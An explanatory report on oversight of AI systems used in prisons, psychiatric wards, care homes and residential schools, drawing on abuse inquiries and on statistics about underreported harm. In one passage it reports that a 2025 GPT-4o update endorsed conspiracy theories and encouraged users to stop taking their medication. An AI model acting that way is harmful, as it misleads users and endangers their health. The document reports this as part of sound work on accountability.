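# Overseeing AI used on people who cannot leave or complain

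## Closed institutions, the AI used in them and the bodies that watch them

A closed institution is a place where people live under others' control and cannot freely leave because of law, illness, age or dependence. Prisons, psychiatric wards, care homes and residential schools are all closed institutions, though they serve quite different purposes and many people in the last three are there for their own benefit. All four now use artificial intelligence (AI). Software transcribes prisoners' phone calls, estimates a sleeping patient's breathing rate from a camera feed, alerts staff when a care home resident falls, and scans what a pupil types on a school laptop.

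The subject of such a system is the person it watches, scores or makes decisions about. Subjects rarely choose the system and often never see what it produces. Somebody has to find the mistakes it makes about them. With most software, dissatisfied customers notice mistakes and complain or go elsewhere, but people in closed institutions are badly placed to do either.

### What stops people leaving or objecting

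Prisoners are locked up by court order, which need not follow a conviction. In New Zealand, 45 percent of prisoners in 2024 were on remand, waiting in custody for their cases to be heard, up from 20 percent ten years earlier, according to the Department of Corrections' *Long-Term Insights Briefing* (2026). Prisoners can complain, and prison systems commonly have a form for it, but the officers they complain about still control their cells, jobs, visits and phone calls.

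Some patients on psychiatric wards are detained under mental health law, which can apply to people who have committed no offence. Others came voluntarily but may still be stopped from leaving. In England, for instance, a doctor can hold a voluntary inpatient for up to 72 hours while colleagues decide whether to detain them. Complaining is difficult because the staff who hear a complaint are also assessing the patient's state of mind, and may mistake an accurate report for a symptom.

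Dementia can keep care home residents from leaving, and many homes also have a door code. A resident with advanced dementia may have forgotten an incident by the time anyone asks, or may no longer have the words to describe it. Residents with clear minds may still need staff to wash them or lift them out of bed, which makes it hard to move out and risky to quarrel with the staff. Parents or a public authority place children in residential schools, and the children cannot discharge themselves. Adults at the school control much of their contact with home, and some disabled pupils do not speak.

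Fear of reprisal can also keep even an articulate adult quiet. An anonymous nursing home resident in UConn Today's *They Will Come at Me* (2023) said, "I am nervous now that I said something." For *A Bridge Over Scary Water* (2024), the gerontologist Eilon Caspi interviewed 50 representatives of the ombudsman programmes that take up residents' complaints in 32 US states. They described dozens of forms of retaliation, and said that subtle ones were more common than blatant ones and harder to prove. Because their job is to handle complaints, their experience cannot show how common retaliation is across all homes. Caspi also cites a Connecticut survey in which 23 percent of nursing home residents worried about retaliation if they raised concerns. That figure is nearly two decades old, comes from one state, and leaves out anyone too ill to answer questions. Caspi adds that most direct-care workers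 are compassionate and want the best for residents.

Some care home residents in England fear being evicted if they complain. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that residents lack security of tenure, and that too many are afraid to speak out or even to use rights they already have.

### Exit, voice and product feedback

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called the two responses to bad treatment exit and voice. Exit means leaving, such as by changing supplier, quitting a job or moving away. Voice means objecting to try to get things put right. Hirschman explained in *Exit and Voice* (2018) that customers who leave alert a firm to a problem but give little clue what it is. Voice provides much more information, but it takes effort and can bring reprisals. Management has a reason to listen to a complainer who could plausibly leave, and where leaving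 is impossible or very difficult, people would be expected to use voice instead.

Ordinary users of AI who feel unable to leave sometimes protest instead. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users who had grown attached to the model campaigned publicly under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) explains the campaign in Hirschman's terms, arguing that users had only collective pressure left because they relied on ChatGPT for work and study and did not believe that the companion they knew could move to another provider. The people reading their posts did not control their meals or medication, as staff in a closed institution might.

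Being unable to leave a closed institution also tends to make it harder to complain, because the complainer has to stay there afterwards. Where residents lack security of tenure, the home can even threaten to make them leave. A formal right to complain does not solve this by itself. Bomhoff and Friele, in *Complaints in long-term care facilities for older persons*, note that Dutch health policy presents complaining as a key patient right and a possible route to better care, yet long-term care facilities there register relatively few complaints.

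Hirschman also took up the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell's distinction between vertical voice, which is complaining to those in charge, and horizontal voice, which is members talking among themselves. Horizontal voice usually has to come first. A patient who spends most of the day alone in a room, or a resident who can no longer follow a conversation, is unlikely to find out that the person next door has the same complaint.

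Ordinary product feedback relies on people being able to leave (exit) and complain (voice). In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users began complaining online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company reversed the update about a week later, according to Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. OpenAI's earlier checks had not stopped the release. By its own description, these checks include trials with a small number of users, which it judges by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Users in these trials can exercise voice by giving a thumbs-down and exit by using the product less.

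Even with hundreds of millions of people free to complain, this worked partly by luck. Dai and colleagues point out that the fault seemed to affect all kinds of users and led to funny or alarming posts, whereas a failure that affects a small group in an undramatic way may never get that kind of attention. A patient on a camera-monitored ward is even worse off, because the room has no feedback button and the usage figures record how often nurses open the software.

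Exit can also mean refusing a particular use of AI without leaving the institution. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) treats an appeal against an AI decision as a form of voice and an opt-out from AI assessment as a form of exit. In this sense, a prisoner could still, in principle, decline an interview with a chatbot. An opt-in system, which stays off until the subject or someone lawfully deciding for them agrees, gives more protection because it does not depend on anyone daring to refuse. It is harder to say how free such agreement can be when the person asking for it also controls the subject's confinement.

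### Subjects, operators, buyers and vendors

The vendor is the company that sells and maintains a system. The operator is the institution and the staff who use it. The buyer signs the contract, and may be the institution itself or a body above it, such as a prisons ministry, a hospital trust, a care home chain or a school district. Someone who pays for a chatbot subscription is both buyer and operator, and also suffers if the answers are bad. In a closed institution, the subject is usually neither the buyer nor the operator.

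*Technology Before, During, and After Incarceration* (Eiger, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) documented this split in the American prison market. In September 2025, one of the researchers collected advertising material from 53 technology vendors at the congress of the American Correctional Association, the country's largest annual trade show of its kind. The team then searched online for the companies' other products. They sorted the resulting 122 products into 11 categories and noted each category's intended "target" and expected "user".

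The target and the user differ in nine of the eleven categories. Communication surveillance, for example, targets incarcerated people and whoever they talk to, and prison staff use it. The target and the user are the same only in technology for incarcerated people themselves, which covers communication, media and education services. The remaining category, infrastructure, has no target. Policing tools, sentencing algorithms and the electronic monitoring of people outside prison do not really concern closed institutions, but without those three categories, target and user still differ in six of the remaining eight.

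The boundaries of the one matching category are unclear. Companies such as Securus and ViaPath, which provide prisoners' calls and messages, also advertise products for analysing them, so a prisoner phoning home may be the user of one product and the target of another. Aida, a chatbot that the vendor Vant4ge sells for interviewing people when they arrive at a prison or jail, is also hard to classify. The prisoner talks to the chatbot, and Eiger and colleagues at one point call the prisoner the immediate user, but they classify prison staff as the user. That seems the better description, since the interview is meant to inform decisions about the prisoner's housing, supervision and access to programmes.

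The catalogue records what companies advertised around one event in one country, so it cannot show how many prisons bought a given product or whether the product works. Not all 122 products use AI. Eiger and colleagues describe their research as qualitative and do not claim that the list is complete. The finding about targets and users is more reliable than the counts because it follows from what the products are for.

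Feedback on an AI system normally goes from the operator that contracted for it to the vendor. Dai and colleagues give the example of an AI medical scribe, software that writes up doctors' appointments. The hospital system collects reports from the healthcare workers who use the tool, not from the patients whose words it records, and passes them to the developer. Dai and colleagues' general scheme is broader. Anyone a system affects could submit a report, and a government body or nonprofit could collect the reports instead of the hospital.

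The European Union's AI Act relies on much the same channel. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, "deployers" (operators) of high-risk systems must monitor how a system runs and, where relevant, inform the "provider" (vendor). If they have reason to think that the system presents certain serious risks, they must also notify a public authority and suspend its use. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires vendors to collect performance data from operators or other sources throughout a system's life. Those other sources could include subjects, but the wording doesn't require vendors to ask them. The same article exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities, which under the Act include bodies that carry out criminal penalties.

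Official thinking about adopting technology can also leave out the people it is used on. The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) summarises a British expert roundtable on supervising offenders in the community, outside closed institutions. It lists staff buy-in and training, the involvement of technology companies, and compatibility with other data and services as conditions for success, but does not list the views of the people under supervision.

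People who have no contract with a consumer AI company also often lack a clear way to complain. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), an audit of 93 AI products that recreate dead people, found a reasonably clear process for reporting impersonation or requesting removal in only 11. Another 52 had a generic report process, which may leave someone without an account unsure what evidence to send or who will decide. Eighteen had no visible way to object.

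Operators' feedback is still useful and often helps subjects. For example, a false alert, raised when nothing requires action, can wake a patient and waste a nurse's time, so the nurse has good reason to report it. Feedback is less reliable for errors that cause staff no trouble. If a risk score wrongly marks a prisoner as dangerous and staff keep the prisoner under tight restrictions, the score looks right to them when no violence follows.

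### What the systems do

Call monitoring is well established in American prisons and jails. One Securus product identifies speakers by their voices, and another transcribes calls so that investigators can search them for keywords. Verus, from the company LeoTech, is also designed to interpret slang. Telephone calls are one of the main ways prisoners can tell outsiders what is happening to them, so monitoring can also pick up their complaints. Eiger and colleagues cite Reuters reporting that Verus had flagged attempts to expose cover-ups of COVID-19 outbreaks in detention facilities.

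Violence prediction estimates who is likely to hurt someone. Aida flags possible risks of violence, suicide and self-harm from its interviews, and researchers have trained models for psychiatric wards on staff notes about patients. Such a flag can lead to help or to isolation. Eiger and colleagues warn that prisoners in the United States who disclose suicidal thoughts often end up in solitary confinement.

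Vision-based monitoring software reads a camera feed to estimate vital signs, location or activity and to alert staff. On a psychiatric ward, it can let a nurse check at night that a patient is breathing without opening the door, but it requires a camera in the bedroom. Care homes use fall detection, which may also rely on cameras, or on radar, floor sensors or a wearable device. Pain recognition software is meant for people who cannot say that they are in pain. PainChek, an Australian smartphone app, looks for small facial movements associated with pain and combines them with a checklist that the carer fills in. The software then reports pain on the person's behalf, which is useful if its readings are right but a serious problem if staff trust a wrong reading over the person's behaviour.

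Monitoring software on pupils' devices scans searches, messages and documents for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, and alerts school staff. Day pupils can use another device at home, but a boarder may also use the monitored laptop to message a parent in the evening.

Closed institutions are likely to use more AI. In a briefing that looks ahead to 2050, the New Zealand Department of Corrections discusses video analytics and facial recognition that could track prisoners in real time, which it thinks might make both prisoners and staff safer. It also sees uses that prisoners might welcome, such as remote medical appointments and better contact with their families. The briefing is not government policy.

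### The bodies that look in from outside

An inspectorate is a public body that visits institutions, judges conditions and publishes its findings. In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and care homes, and Ofsted inspects residential special schools. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Prisons inspects prisons in England and Wales.

A national preventive mechanism is an independent body that visits places of detention to prevent ill-treatment. The Optional Protocol to the United Nations Convention against Torture gives it the right to choose which places to visit, to go without waiting for an allegation, and to speak to detained people in private. Some countries create a new body for this, while the United Kingdom has given the role to a group of existing inspectorates and monitors. The United States has not joined the protocol.

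An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates individual complaints against an institution, and who in most systems can recommend a remedy but cannot order one. Despite their title, American long-term care ombudsmen, the people Caspi interviewed, work more like advocates. Federal law requires every state to have an ombudsman programme, and its staff and volunteers visit residents, take up their complaints and press for improvements in the care system.

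An advocate is someone independent of the institution who helps a subject speak, or speaks for them. Most patients detained under England's Mental Health Act have a right to one. Advocates can attend meetings, explain rights and put a patient's case, but the clinicians or a tribunal still make the decision.

Lay visitors are members of the public, usually volunteers, who regularly go into an institution, talk to anyone who wants to talk and report what they see. Every prison in England and Wales has a group of them called an Independent Monitoring Board. Its members can enter at any time and speak to prisoners out of officers' hearing.

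## Inquiries into abuse: how it stayed hidden and what exposed it

Outside bodies could enter all six places in this section, and people there still suffered serious harm. Two were English hospitals for people with learning disabilities, Winterbourne View and Whorlton Hall. The others were Muckamore Abbey, a similar hospital in Northern Ireland; Oakden, a state-run home in South Australia for older people with mental illness; the Hesley Group's residential special schools in Doncaster, in the north of England; and Marcy, a state prison in New York. AI played no part in hiding or exposing the abuse. But AI systems in closed institutions often draw on records that staff write and send alerts to the institution's managers, so it matters how reliable those records were and how managers responded when staff were causing the harm.

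### Six cases

Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol, opened in 2006. In May 2011 the BBC programme Panorama broadcast an undercover reporter's footage of staff assaulting and mistreating adults with learning disabilities and autism, which led to an official review, Flynn's *Winterbourne View Hospital* (2012). Police had recorded 29 calls about the hospital, and from 2008 the local council received 40 safeguarding alerts (formal reports that someone may be at risk). The law firm Shoosmiths (2012), which cites these figures from the review, adds that police tended to believe the professionals over worried relatives. A senior nurse, Terry Bryan, had warned managers and the regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), before he went to the BBC. The CQC's chair said afterwards, "We did not respond as we should have."

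Eight years later another Panorama reporter took a job as a care worker at Whorlton Hall, a private hospital in County Durham. She filmed colleagues taunting, intimidating and repeatedly restraining patients with learning disabilities or autism, according to BioEdge's *BBC films abuse of mentally ill*. Medical Independent reports that the CQC had inspected the hospital seven times between 2015 and 2019 without identifying abuse. The CQC had rated it good in 2017. Inspectors had drafted a critical report in 2015, but the CQC did not publish it until after the broadcast.

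Oakden's residents were old and mentally ill, and many had dementia. The home closed in 2017 after the family of one resident, Bob Spriggs, went public. They said he had received ten times his prescribed dose of medication and had unexplained bruises before he died, according to YourLifeChoices' *Oakden a shameful chapter*. A year earlier, the federal accreditation agency had found that Oakden met every one of its standards. The state's anti-corruption commissioner, Bruce Lander, made findings of maladministration against five people and the responsible public authority. AdelaideAZ's *Gillman land sale and Oakden mental health abuse major issues* describes his report as finding routine abuse over a decade. In his own summary, in ICAC South Australia's *A Shameful Chapter in South Australia's History* (2018), Lander put more weight on neglect, writing that residents were "poorly cared for,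 forgotten and ignored". The case later helped prompt a South Australian trial of AI cameras in care homes.

A national review looked at the experiences of 108 disabled children and young adults at the Hesley schools, which were also registered as children's homes. Staffordshire Safeguarding Children Board's *Safeguarding Children with Disabilities and Complex Health Needs* (2023) notes that most did not speak and lived very far from home. The National Children's Bureau, whose strategic director led the review, says it found physical violence, neglect, emotional abuse and sexual harm. Ofsted had rated the homes good. The Children's Commissioner's *A statement on the Phase 1 report* credits the children, parents and staff who spoke out.

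Muckamore Abbey is a public hospital run by the Belfast Health and Social Care Trust. Almost all the patients in the case had severe learning disabilities or autism, and most could not speak. In the Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry's *Chair's Address Introducing the Report* (2026), Tom Kark describes physical abuse, neglect, overmedication and the misuse of restraint and seclusion (confining a patient alone in a room they cannot leave). He also praises the many staff who worked with compassion. Families had noticed grip marks, black eyes and broken bones, and some were afraid that complaining would bring retribution on their relative. According to the inquiry's *Easy Read Version of Executive Summary* (2026), some patients became frightened of returning after a visit home. Their fear was evidence that something was wrong, even though they could not describe what had happened to them.

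Robert Brooks, a 43-year-old prisoner at Marcy, died after officers beat him in the prison infirmary on 9 December 2024 while he was handcuffed. Two years earlier, an independent monitor, the Correctional Association of New York, had visited the prison because it had received more than 25 prisoners' letters in a few months. It carried out 117 interviews in the prison, which held 909 people. Its *Post-Visit Briefing and Recommendations* (2023) describes prisoners' reports of "rampant abuse by staff" and calls on two state investigative offices to investigate them and publish their findings. About 80 percent of the prisoners surveyed reported facing or witnessing verbal, physical or sexual abuse by staff, according to Truthout's *Officials knew about violence in prison where Robert Brooks was fatally beaten*. That figure combines insults with assaults and victims with witnesses, so it does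 not show what share of prisoners officers had hurt.

| Place | People harmed | Known period | Earlier warnings | Rating or accreditation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winterbourne View, England | Adults with learning disabilities or autism | Alerts from 2008; broadcast in 2011 | Police calls, safeguarding alerts, a nurse | Registered with the regulator, before today's ratings existed | Whistleblower, then undercover reporter |
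| Whorlton Hall, England | Adults with learning disabilities or autism | Broadcast in 2019; start unknown | Critical draft inspection report, 2015 | Good | Undercover reporter |
| Oakden, South Australia | Older people with mental illness or dementia | About ten years to 2017 | Earlier complaints and failed standards | Fully accredited in 2016 | A resident's family |
| Hesley schools, England | Disabled children and young adults, mostly non-speaking | 2018 to 2021 under review | Separate concerns about individual children and staff | Good | Children, parents and staff |
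| Muckamore Abbey, Northern Ireland | Adults with severe learning disabilities or autism, mostly non-speaking | Inquiry covered 1999 to 2021 | Injuries, complaints, a 2012 ward investigation | None; the inspectorate gives no ratings | A father's questions, then camera footage |
| Marcy prison, New York | Adult prisoners | Reports of abuse by 2022; killing in 2024 | Letters, complaints, the monitor's report | No rating from its independent monitor | Body-camera footage of a killing |

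### How the warnings got lost

People in all six places had noticed something wrong before the public heard about it. At Oakden, the problem was that they were mostly insiders. According to a passage from Lander's report quoted by Civil Liberties Australia, people who worked there held nearly all the information about poor care. At Muckamore, relatives also had plenty of information, but when they took it to staff, they usually got an innocent explanation, such as that bruises came from self-injury or fights between patients. The Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry accepts that some of these explanations were true, but by no means all. According to Patient Safety Learning's (2026) summary of the inquiry's report, families began to doubt them when marks appeared on parts of the body that are hard to injure oneself, or kept appearing in similar patterns.

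Twenty similar bruises on patients who share a ward are much easier to interpret than a single bruise, provided that somebody compares them. Muckamore's staff investigated incidents one at a time and often settled complaints at ward level, so the trust did not know how many there were. When the trust collected figures, it combined them with those from its other services, which hid what was happening at Muckamore. Its leaders attributed a sharp increase in recorded violence after 2011 to better reporting. Better reporting can have that effect, but the use of seclusion was also rising, and nobody considered the two trends alongside the complaints and staff shortages.

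The trust had a good chance to do so in 2012, when care workers from a private company reported physical and verbal abuse of patients on Muckamore's Ennis ward. David Bingham and two other independent reviewers examined the episode in a 2020 report on the hospital's leadership, which he later submitted to the inquiry in *Statement of David Bingham* (2023). The investigation into the allegations took 11 months, and some patients were interviewed months after the allegations were made, which made them less likely to be able to give useful evidence. Prosecutors charged two workers, but neither ended up with a conviction. The trust spent about £500,000 on monitors who watched the ward around the clock for nine months, and conditions there improved considerably.

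But investigators did not ask whether staff on other wards behaved the same way, and nobody took the finished report to the trust's board. Bingham's team call this a missed opportunity, though they concede it is conjecture to say a wider investigation would have prevented the later abuse.

The pattern of abuse at the Hesley schools could have stayed hidden even if nobody had made a bad decision. The 108 children came from 55 local authorities, or about two from each, according to the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Safeguarding children with disabilities and complex health needs in residential settings*. An authority that carefully followed up every concern about its own children could still have taken each one for an isolated problem.

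Complaints also failed for lack of proof. Investigations at Muckamore were often inconclusive because patients could not give direct evidence. Prisoners in New York's state prisons could speak, but investigators substantiated only 40 of the nearly 1,200 complaints of excessive force they filed in 2024, or about 3 percent, according to WRVO (2026), a public radio station reporting on the outside review that the state's governor ordered after Brooks's death. Some of the other complaints may have been false or exaggerated. But *New York's Prisons Are Stuck in Their Brutal Past, Independent Review Finds* (Gelardi, 2026) reports that the reviewers interviewed former officers from Marcy and a nearby prison, where officers killed another man in March 2025, and nearly all of them acknowledged that "goon squads" beat prisoners they found difficult. The officers' accounts and the 3 percent figure are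 unlikely to both be accurate guides to how often officers abused prisoners.

The prison agency says it has already carried out several of the recommendations and that allegations of excessive force fell by 42 percent in 2025. Officers may have used less force, or fewer prisoners may have thought it worth complaining.

As for inspectors, they visited Muckamore more than 100 times between 2009 and 2019. They found staff shortages, weak safeguarding and too much restraint, but not the abuse. They relied heavily on documents, spoke relatively little to patients and families, and acknowledged that staff behaved differently when they arrived. For years they also inspected ward by ward, and an earlier review by Flynn found that their reports gave no overall view of the hospital, according to The Detail's *Muckamore report falsely cites RQIA as regulator of hospital*. In fairness to the inspectorate,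 it was not legally the hospital's regulator, as The Detail's headline indicates. (Whether inspections usually do better than this is a matter for studies of many institutions.)

Marcy's monitor did much better. Its representatives talked to prisoners and said publicly that the allegations deserved investigation. They had the right to enter the prison and ask questions, but could only recommend that others act.

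Software that relies on an institution's own records could inherit these problems. Suppose a vendor had trained a model on Muckamore's incident forms to predict which patients would be violent or injure themselves. Where a worker had caused a bruise and blamed the patient, the model would have counted the bruise as evidence against the patient. Testing the model on more forms from the same wards would not have revealed the mistake. But software that combined records of complaints, injuries and seclusion across wards might have spotted what managers missed, though it would still have needed to alert someone willing to suspect the staff.

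### Cameras that staff thought were off

Muckamore's managers began discussing cameras in August 2012, before the Ennis allegations. A senior social worker suggested them because patients were attacking each other and staff. The case for cameras grew stronger when the Ennis investigators could not reconcile conflicting accounts. In 2015 contractors fitted motion-activated cameras in the communal areas of several wards and handed over a working system that July.

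The hospital then took two years to agree a policy for using it. Senior nurses heard at their meetings that the cameras were not yet operational, and the trust planned to switch them on officially on 11 September 2017. Bingham's team concluded that the cameras had been recording the whole time, apparently without staff or management knowing, although the trust had been paying a contractor to maintain them.

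On 12 August 2017, a month before the planned start, a healthcare worker assaulted a young man on the psychiatric intensive care ward. A nurse who saw it reported it immediately, but the nurse in charge emailed a colleague to arrange a meeting instead of starting the safeguarding procedure, and the patient's father heard nothing for nine days. The father worked with cameras at another institution, had seen the ones on the ward, and asked for the footage. At a meeting, a manager told him that the cameras were not recording, but he did not accept this. Two days later, another manager mentioned to a colleague that there might be footage after all. The reviewers thought that without the father's persistence the trust would probably not have discovered how much footage there was.

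The recordings turned out to run to more than 300,000 hours. In January 2018 a director wrongly told the trust's board that reviewers had watched a quarter of them. By September the trust had ten outside viewers working five days a week, and the same director expected them to finish that month. At eight hours a day and normal speed, ten people would need about 14 years to watch 300,000 hours. In February 2019 the board heard that about a fifth remained, and the police, frustrated with the trust, seized the recordings that month. The police set up the largest team Northern Ireland had ever assembled for such work. According to a police note in the evidence of the Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry (2024), the man officers asked about the trust's viewing process could not say with complete confidence that anyone had watched all the intensive care footage.

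The footage finally confirmed what families had been saying about injuries. It also led the trust to suspend about 60 staff, who were mostly replaced with agency workers with no specific training in learning disability, so patients remained at risk. The employees who had to review the recordings became isolated, and many of their colleagues reviled them.

At Marcy, too, the crucial recordings were made by accident. Four officers had switched their body cameras on but had not activated them, and in standby mode they recorded video without sound, as the attorney general explained in CBS News' *Video shows beating of inmate Robert Brooks at New York jail*. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *One year since Robert Brooks killing, prison chaos has no end* (2025) reports that the officers did not know this. If the cameras had been off, investigators would have depended much more on what the officers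 chose to report.

These two cases are strong evidence that staff had abused people, but weaker evidence for installing cameras that everyone knows about. Staff who know that a camera is recording may treat people better, but they may also block the view or go elsewhere. The New York reviewers found officers obstructing their body cameras, and The Marshall Project (2025) found cases in which violence continued or got worse after officers took a prisoner into the relatively secluded rooms of an infirmary. A manager therefore could not tell from a fall in recorded incidents whether staff were treating people better or abusing them off camera.

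Hidden cameras avoid this problem but intrude considerably on privacy. In 2011 a woman hid one in her 80-year-old mother's room at a London care home and recorded an assault for which a carer went to prison for 18 months, according to LCCSA's *BBC reveals shocking footage of care home abuse* (2012). Such a camera also films a resident dressing and receiving intimate care, perhaps without her knowledge. After reviewing the CQC's inspections of Whorlton Hall, the psychologist Glynis Murphy recommended that the regulator consider whether detecting abuse was sometimes important enough to justify CCTV or covert surveillance. The Muckamore panel, on which she later sat, wants every facility to consider CCTV but would allow it in private areas only where it is in the person's best interests. Northern Ireland's police go further and support mandatory CCTV in such settings, according to BBC News'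 *Patients' families were 'undoubtedly failed'*.

Somebody also has to look at the footage. Muckamore's inspectorate had the legal power to view it but never did, even after the trust and police had seen it and raised serious concerns. The inquiry recommends that people outside a facility oversee and analyse its recordings. The New York review instead proposes a protocol for each prison's own leaders to check how officers use their body cameras, according to Newsday. Those leaders know the building and can act quickly, but they also have to work with the officers on the film.

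Even with footage, people can disagree about whether abuse took place. CQC inspectors concluded that staff had physically abused children in three cases at Cygnet Joyce Parker, a psychiatric hospital in Coventry where cameras had recorded staff dragging patients. Patient Safety Learning reports that the hospital strongly disputes any allegation of abuse and that police ended their investigation.

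In September 2026 the Thirlwall Inquiry published its final report on the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, after a jury had convicted a nurse there of murdering babies. The UK government responded with urgent work on plans for CCTV in neonatal units, including "cot cams" pointed at babies' cots. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* (2026) gives the cameras two purposes, improving safety and reassuring parents. These purposes could lead to rather different systems. A live picture on a parent's phone may be very reassuring, but to detect deliberate harm, a hospital would also need to keep recordings and have someone suitable examine them. The announcement does not settle who would examine them.

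### Abuse that never reached an inquiry

All six cases are known because somebody found the abuse and made it public. Abuse that stays hidden produces no inquiry report, so case reports cannot show how common abuse is in closed institutions or what share of it comes to light. The CQC received about 50 contacts a month from whistleblowers before the Winterbourne View scandal and more than 500 a month afterwards. Workers probably became more willing to report what they saw, and the regulator more willing to receive it, since care is unlikely to have become ten times worse so quickly. This suggests that much had gone unreported before.

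The missing cases also make it hard to compare ways of finding abuse. If an inspector notices rough handling early and gets the worker removed, no one holds a public inquiry, so inspections may look less effective in the table than they are. Relatives may look more effective than they are, because a resident without visitors is less likely to appear in the table. The kind of harm also affects whether there is an inquiry. Deaths often lead to one, as they have in Essex mental health care, but needless sedation or daily humiliation can easily pass without one.

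Warning signs have the same problem. Muckamore was isolated, short of staff and used a lot of restraint, but so are and do some hospitals where nobody has found systematic abuse. To work out how well these signs predict abuse, researchers would have to compare abusive institutions with similar ones that have no abuse, and they cannot be sure which institutions have none. A vendor that trained software to identify abusive institutions would have to use the known scandals as its positive examples, and its training data would label places with undiscovered abuse as safe.

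Even a long inquiry uncovers only part of what happened. The Muckamore inquiry heard 235 witnesses and covered more than 20 years, yet it considered itself unable to assess how much abuse each patient had suffered. Cameras there started recording in July 2015, but the system recorded over old footage, so about 20 months of recordings were lost and only those from March 2017 onward survived. The cameras never covered bedrooms or bathrooms.

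## Theory and statistics: why few complaints do not mean little harm

An institution with few complaints may be treating people well, or the people it treats badly may not be complaining. Muckamore's leaders faced a similar ambiguity when recorded violence went up, since either the violence or the recording of it could have increased. Fairly simple arithmetic shows why a count of complaints cannot distinguish good treatment from unreported harm, and what other evidence might.

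### From harm to complaint

A harmed person has to get through four steps before there is a complaint to count. They have to recognise that something wrong has happened, be able to express it, dare to express it, and have somebody record it. This gives a formula:

Expected complaints = people harmed × chance of recognising the harm × chance of being able to express it × chance of daring to × chance that somebody records it

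Each chance applies only to people who got through the earlier steps. Multiplying the four chances gives the reporting rate, which is the share of harms that end up on record. The formula is simplified because it counts one harm per person and ignores mistaken complaints.

Moderate obstacles at each step can make the reporting rate very low, because the chances of getting through each step multiply. If the chance is 0.84 at each of the four steps, the reporting rate is about 0.5. If it is 0.47, the rate is about 0.05, and even a perfect system for recording complaints would only raise it to about 0.1. For a resident who cannot communicate, the chance of getting through the second step is close to zero, and a better complaints form will not help unless somebody else fills it in.

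Suppose staff harm 10 people on one ward, where the reporting rate is 0.5, and 40 people on another, where the rate is 0.05. We would expect 5 complaints from the first ward and 2 from the second, so a regulator who ranked the wards by complaints would visit the ward with less harm first. If patients decide independently whether to complain, the chance of no complaints at all is about 13 percent on the second ward, compared with about 0.1 percent on the first.

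We would also expect two complaints from 4 harmed people if half of them complain, or from 200 if 1 in 100 does. Counting for longer makes the estimate more precise, but it still measures the number of people harmed multiplied by the reporting rate. Changes over time are just as ambiguous. For example, the fall in excessive-force allegations in New York's prisons could reflect less excessive force or less reporting.

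A ward with few complaints is not necessarily a bad one. Few complaints are good evidence of little harm if there is some independent reason to think that the reporting rate is high. A steady flow of complaints about food and lost laundry is a modest reason, because it shows that patients can complain and that somebody records what they say, though they may still be afraid to complain about a nurse.

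### Checking nursing-home falls against hospital bills

One way to estimate the reporting rate is to find harms through another source and check how many the institution reported. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for nursing homes, where staff must record residents' falls in regular assessments. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65, uses these assessments to publish each home's rate of falls with major injury. A home looks safer if its staff leave these falls out.

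HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) used a year of Medicare hospital claims to identify 42,236 falls that led to admission for broken bones, dislocations or serious head injuries. It then looked for the assessment that a home must complete when a resident goes into hospital, matching the dates to within a day. The homes had failed to report 18,369 of the falls.

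These injuries put residents in hospital, so they should be among the hardest to overlook, yet only 57 percent were reported. The rate was 73 percent for residents who had lived in the home for more than 100 days and 46 percent for short stays.

Homes with the lowest published fall rates, up to 2 percent, had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls that investigators found, compared with about one-third at homes with published rates of 5 percent or more. One large home in New York reported only 3 of 13 falls. Its published rate was 1.3 percent, against a national average of 3.4 percent, and it had the top rating of five stars.

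HHS OIG suggests that the low published rates probably reflect a failure to report falls rather than fewer falls. Underreporting may not fully explain the gap, because reporting rates in the two groups of homes differed by a factor of about two, while their published fall rates differed by a factor of at least two and a half. Some of the homes with low rates may therefore be safer as well as worse at reporting. Star ratings did not show which homes reported more fully, since five-star homes failed to report 45 percent of falls and one-star homes 43 percent.

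Investigators did not determine why homes left falls out. Some omissions may be innocent, because staff may not know how bad an injury is when the ambulance leaves, but they are supposed to correct the assessment once they find out. The Medicare agency accepted both of the report's recommendations and plans to add hospital claims to its measure of falls, but HHS OIG still lists both as unimplemented. The problem also occurs in home care, where HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* describes a similar comparison.

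The comparison works because the hospital records the injury independently and has no stake in the home's rating. It would be much harder for needless sedation, an insult or a wrong risk score, because these don't usually lead to a hospital bill.

### Estimating the cases that nobody found

Comparing two lists of cases shows which cases are missing from one of them. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, estimates how many are missing from both.

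Suppose an advocate talks to patients and finds 30 who have been harmed. Separately, auditors go through the hospital's records and find 40. Twelve patients are on both lists, so the auditors found 40 percent of the advocate's cases. If they also found 40 percent of all cases, the total is 100. The general formula is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the overlap, or 30 × 40 / 12 = 100. The two lists contain 58 different people, so an estimated 42 more patients were harmed but appear on neither list.

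The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of matches. With 15 matches instead of 12, it would be 80, and with 9 it would be 133. It also depends on four conditions set out in *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*. The sources must be independent, the matching must be accurate, everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and nobody may join or leave the population during the period studied. An institution that knows exactly who lived there in a given month can roughly satisfy the last condition, but independence and equal chances are much harder to achieve.

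| What happens | True number of cases | On both lists | Estimate from lists of 30 and 40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The sources are independent | 100 | 12 | 100 |
| The advocate tells the auditors where to look | 100 | 24 | 50 |
| The auditors mostly skip patients the advocate is helping | 100 | 6 | 200 |
| Another 60 people are invisible to both | 160 | 12 | 100 |

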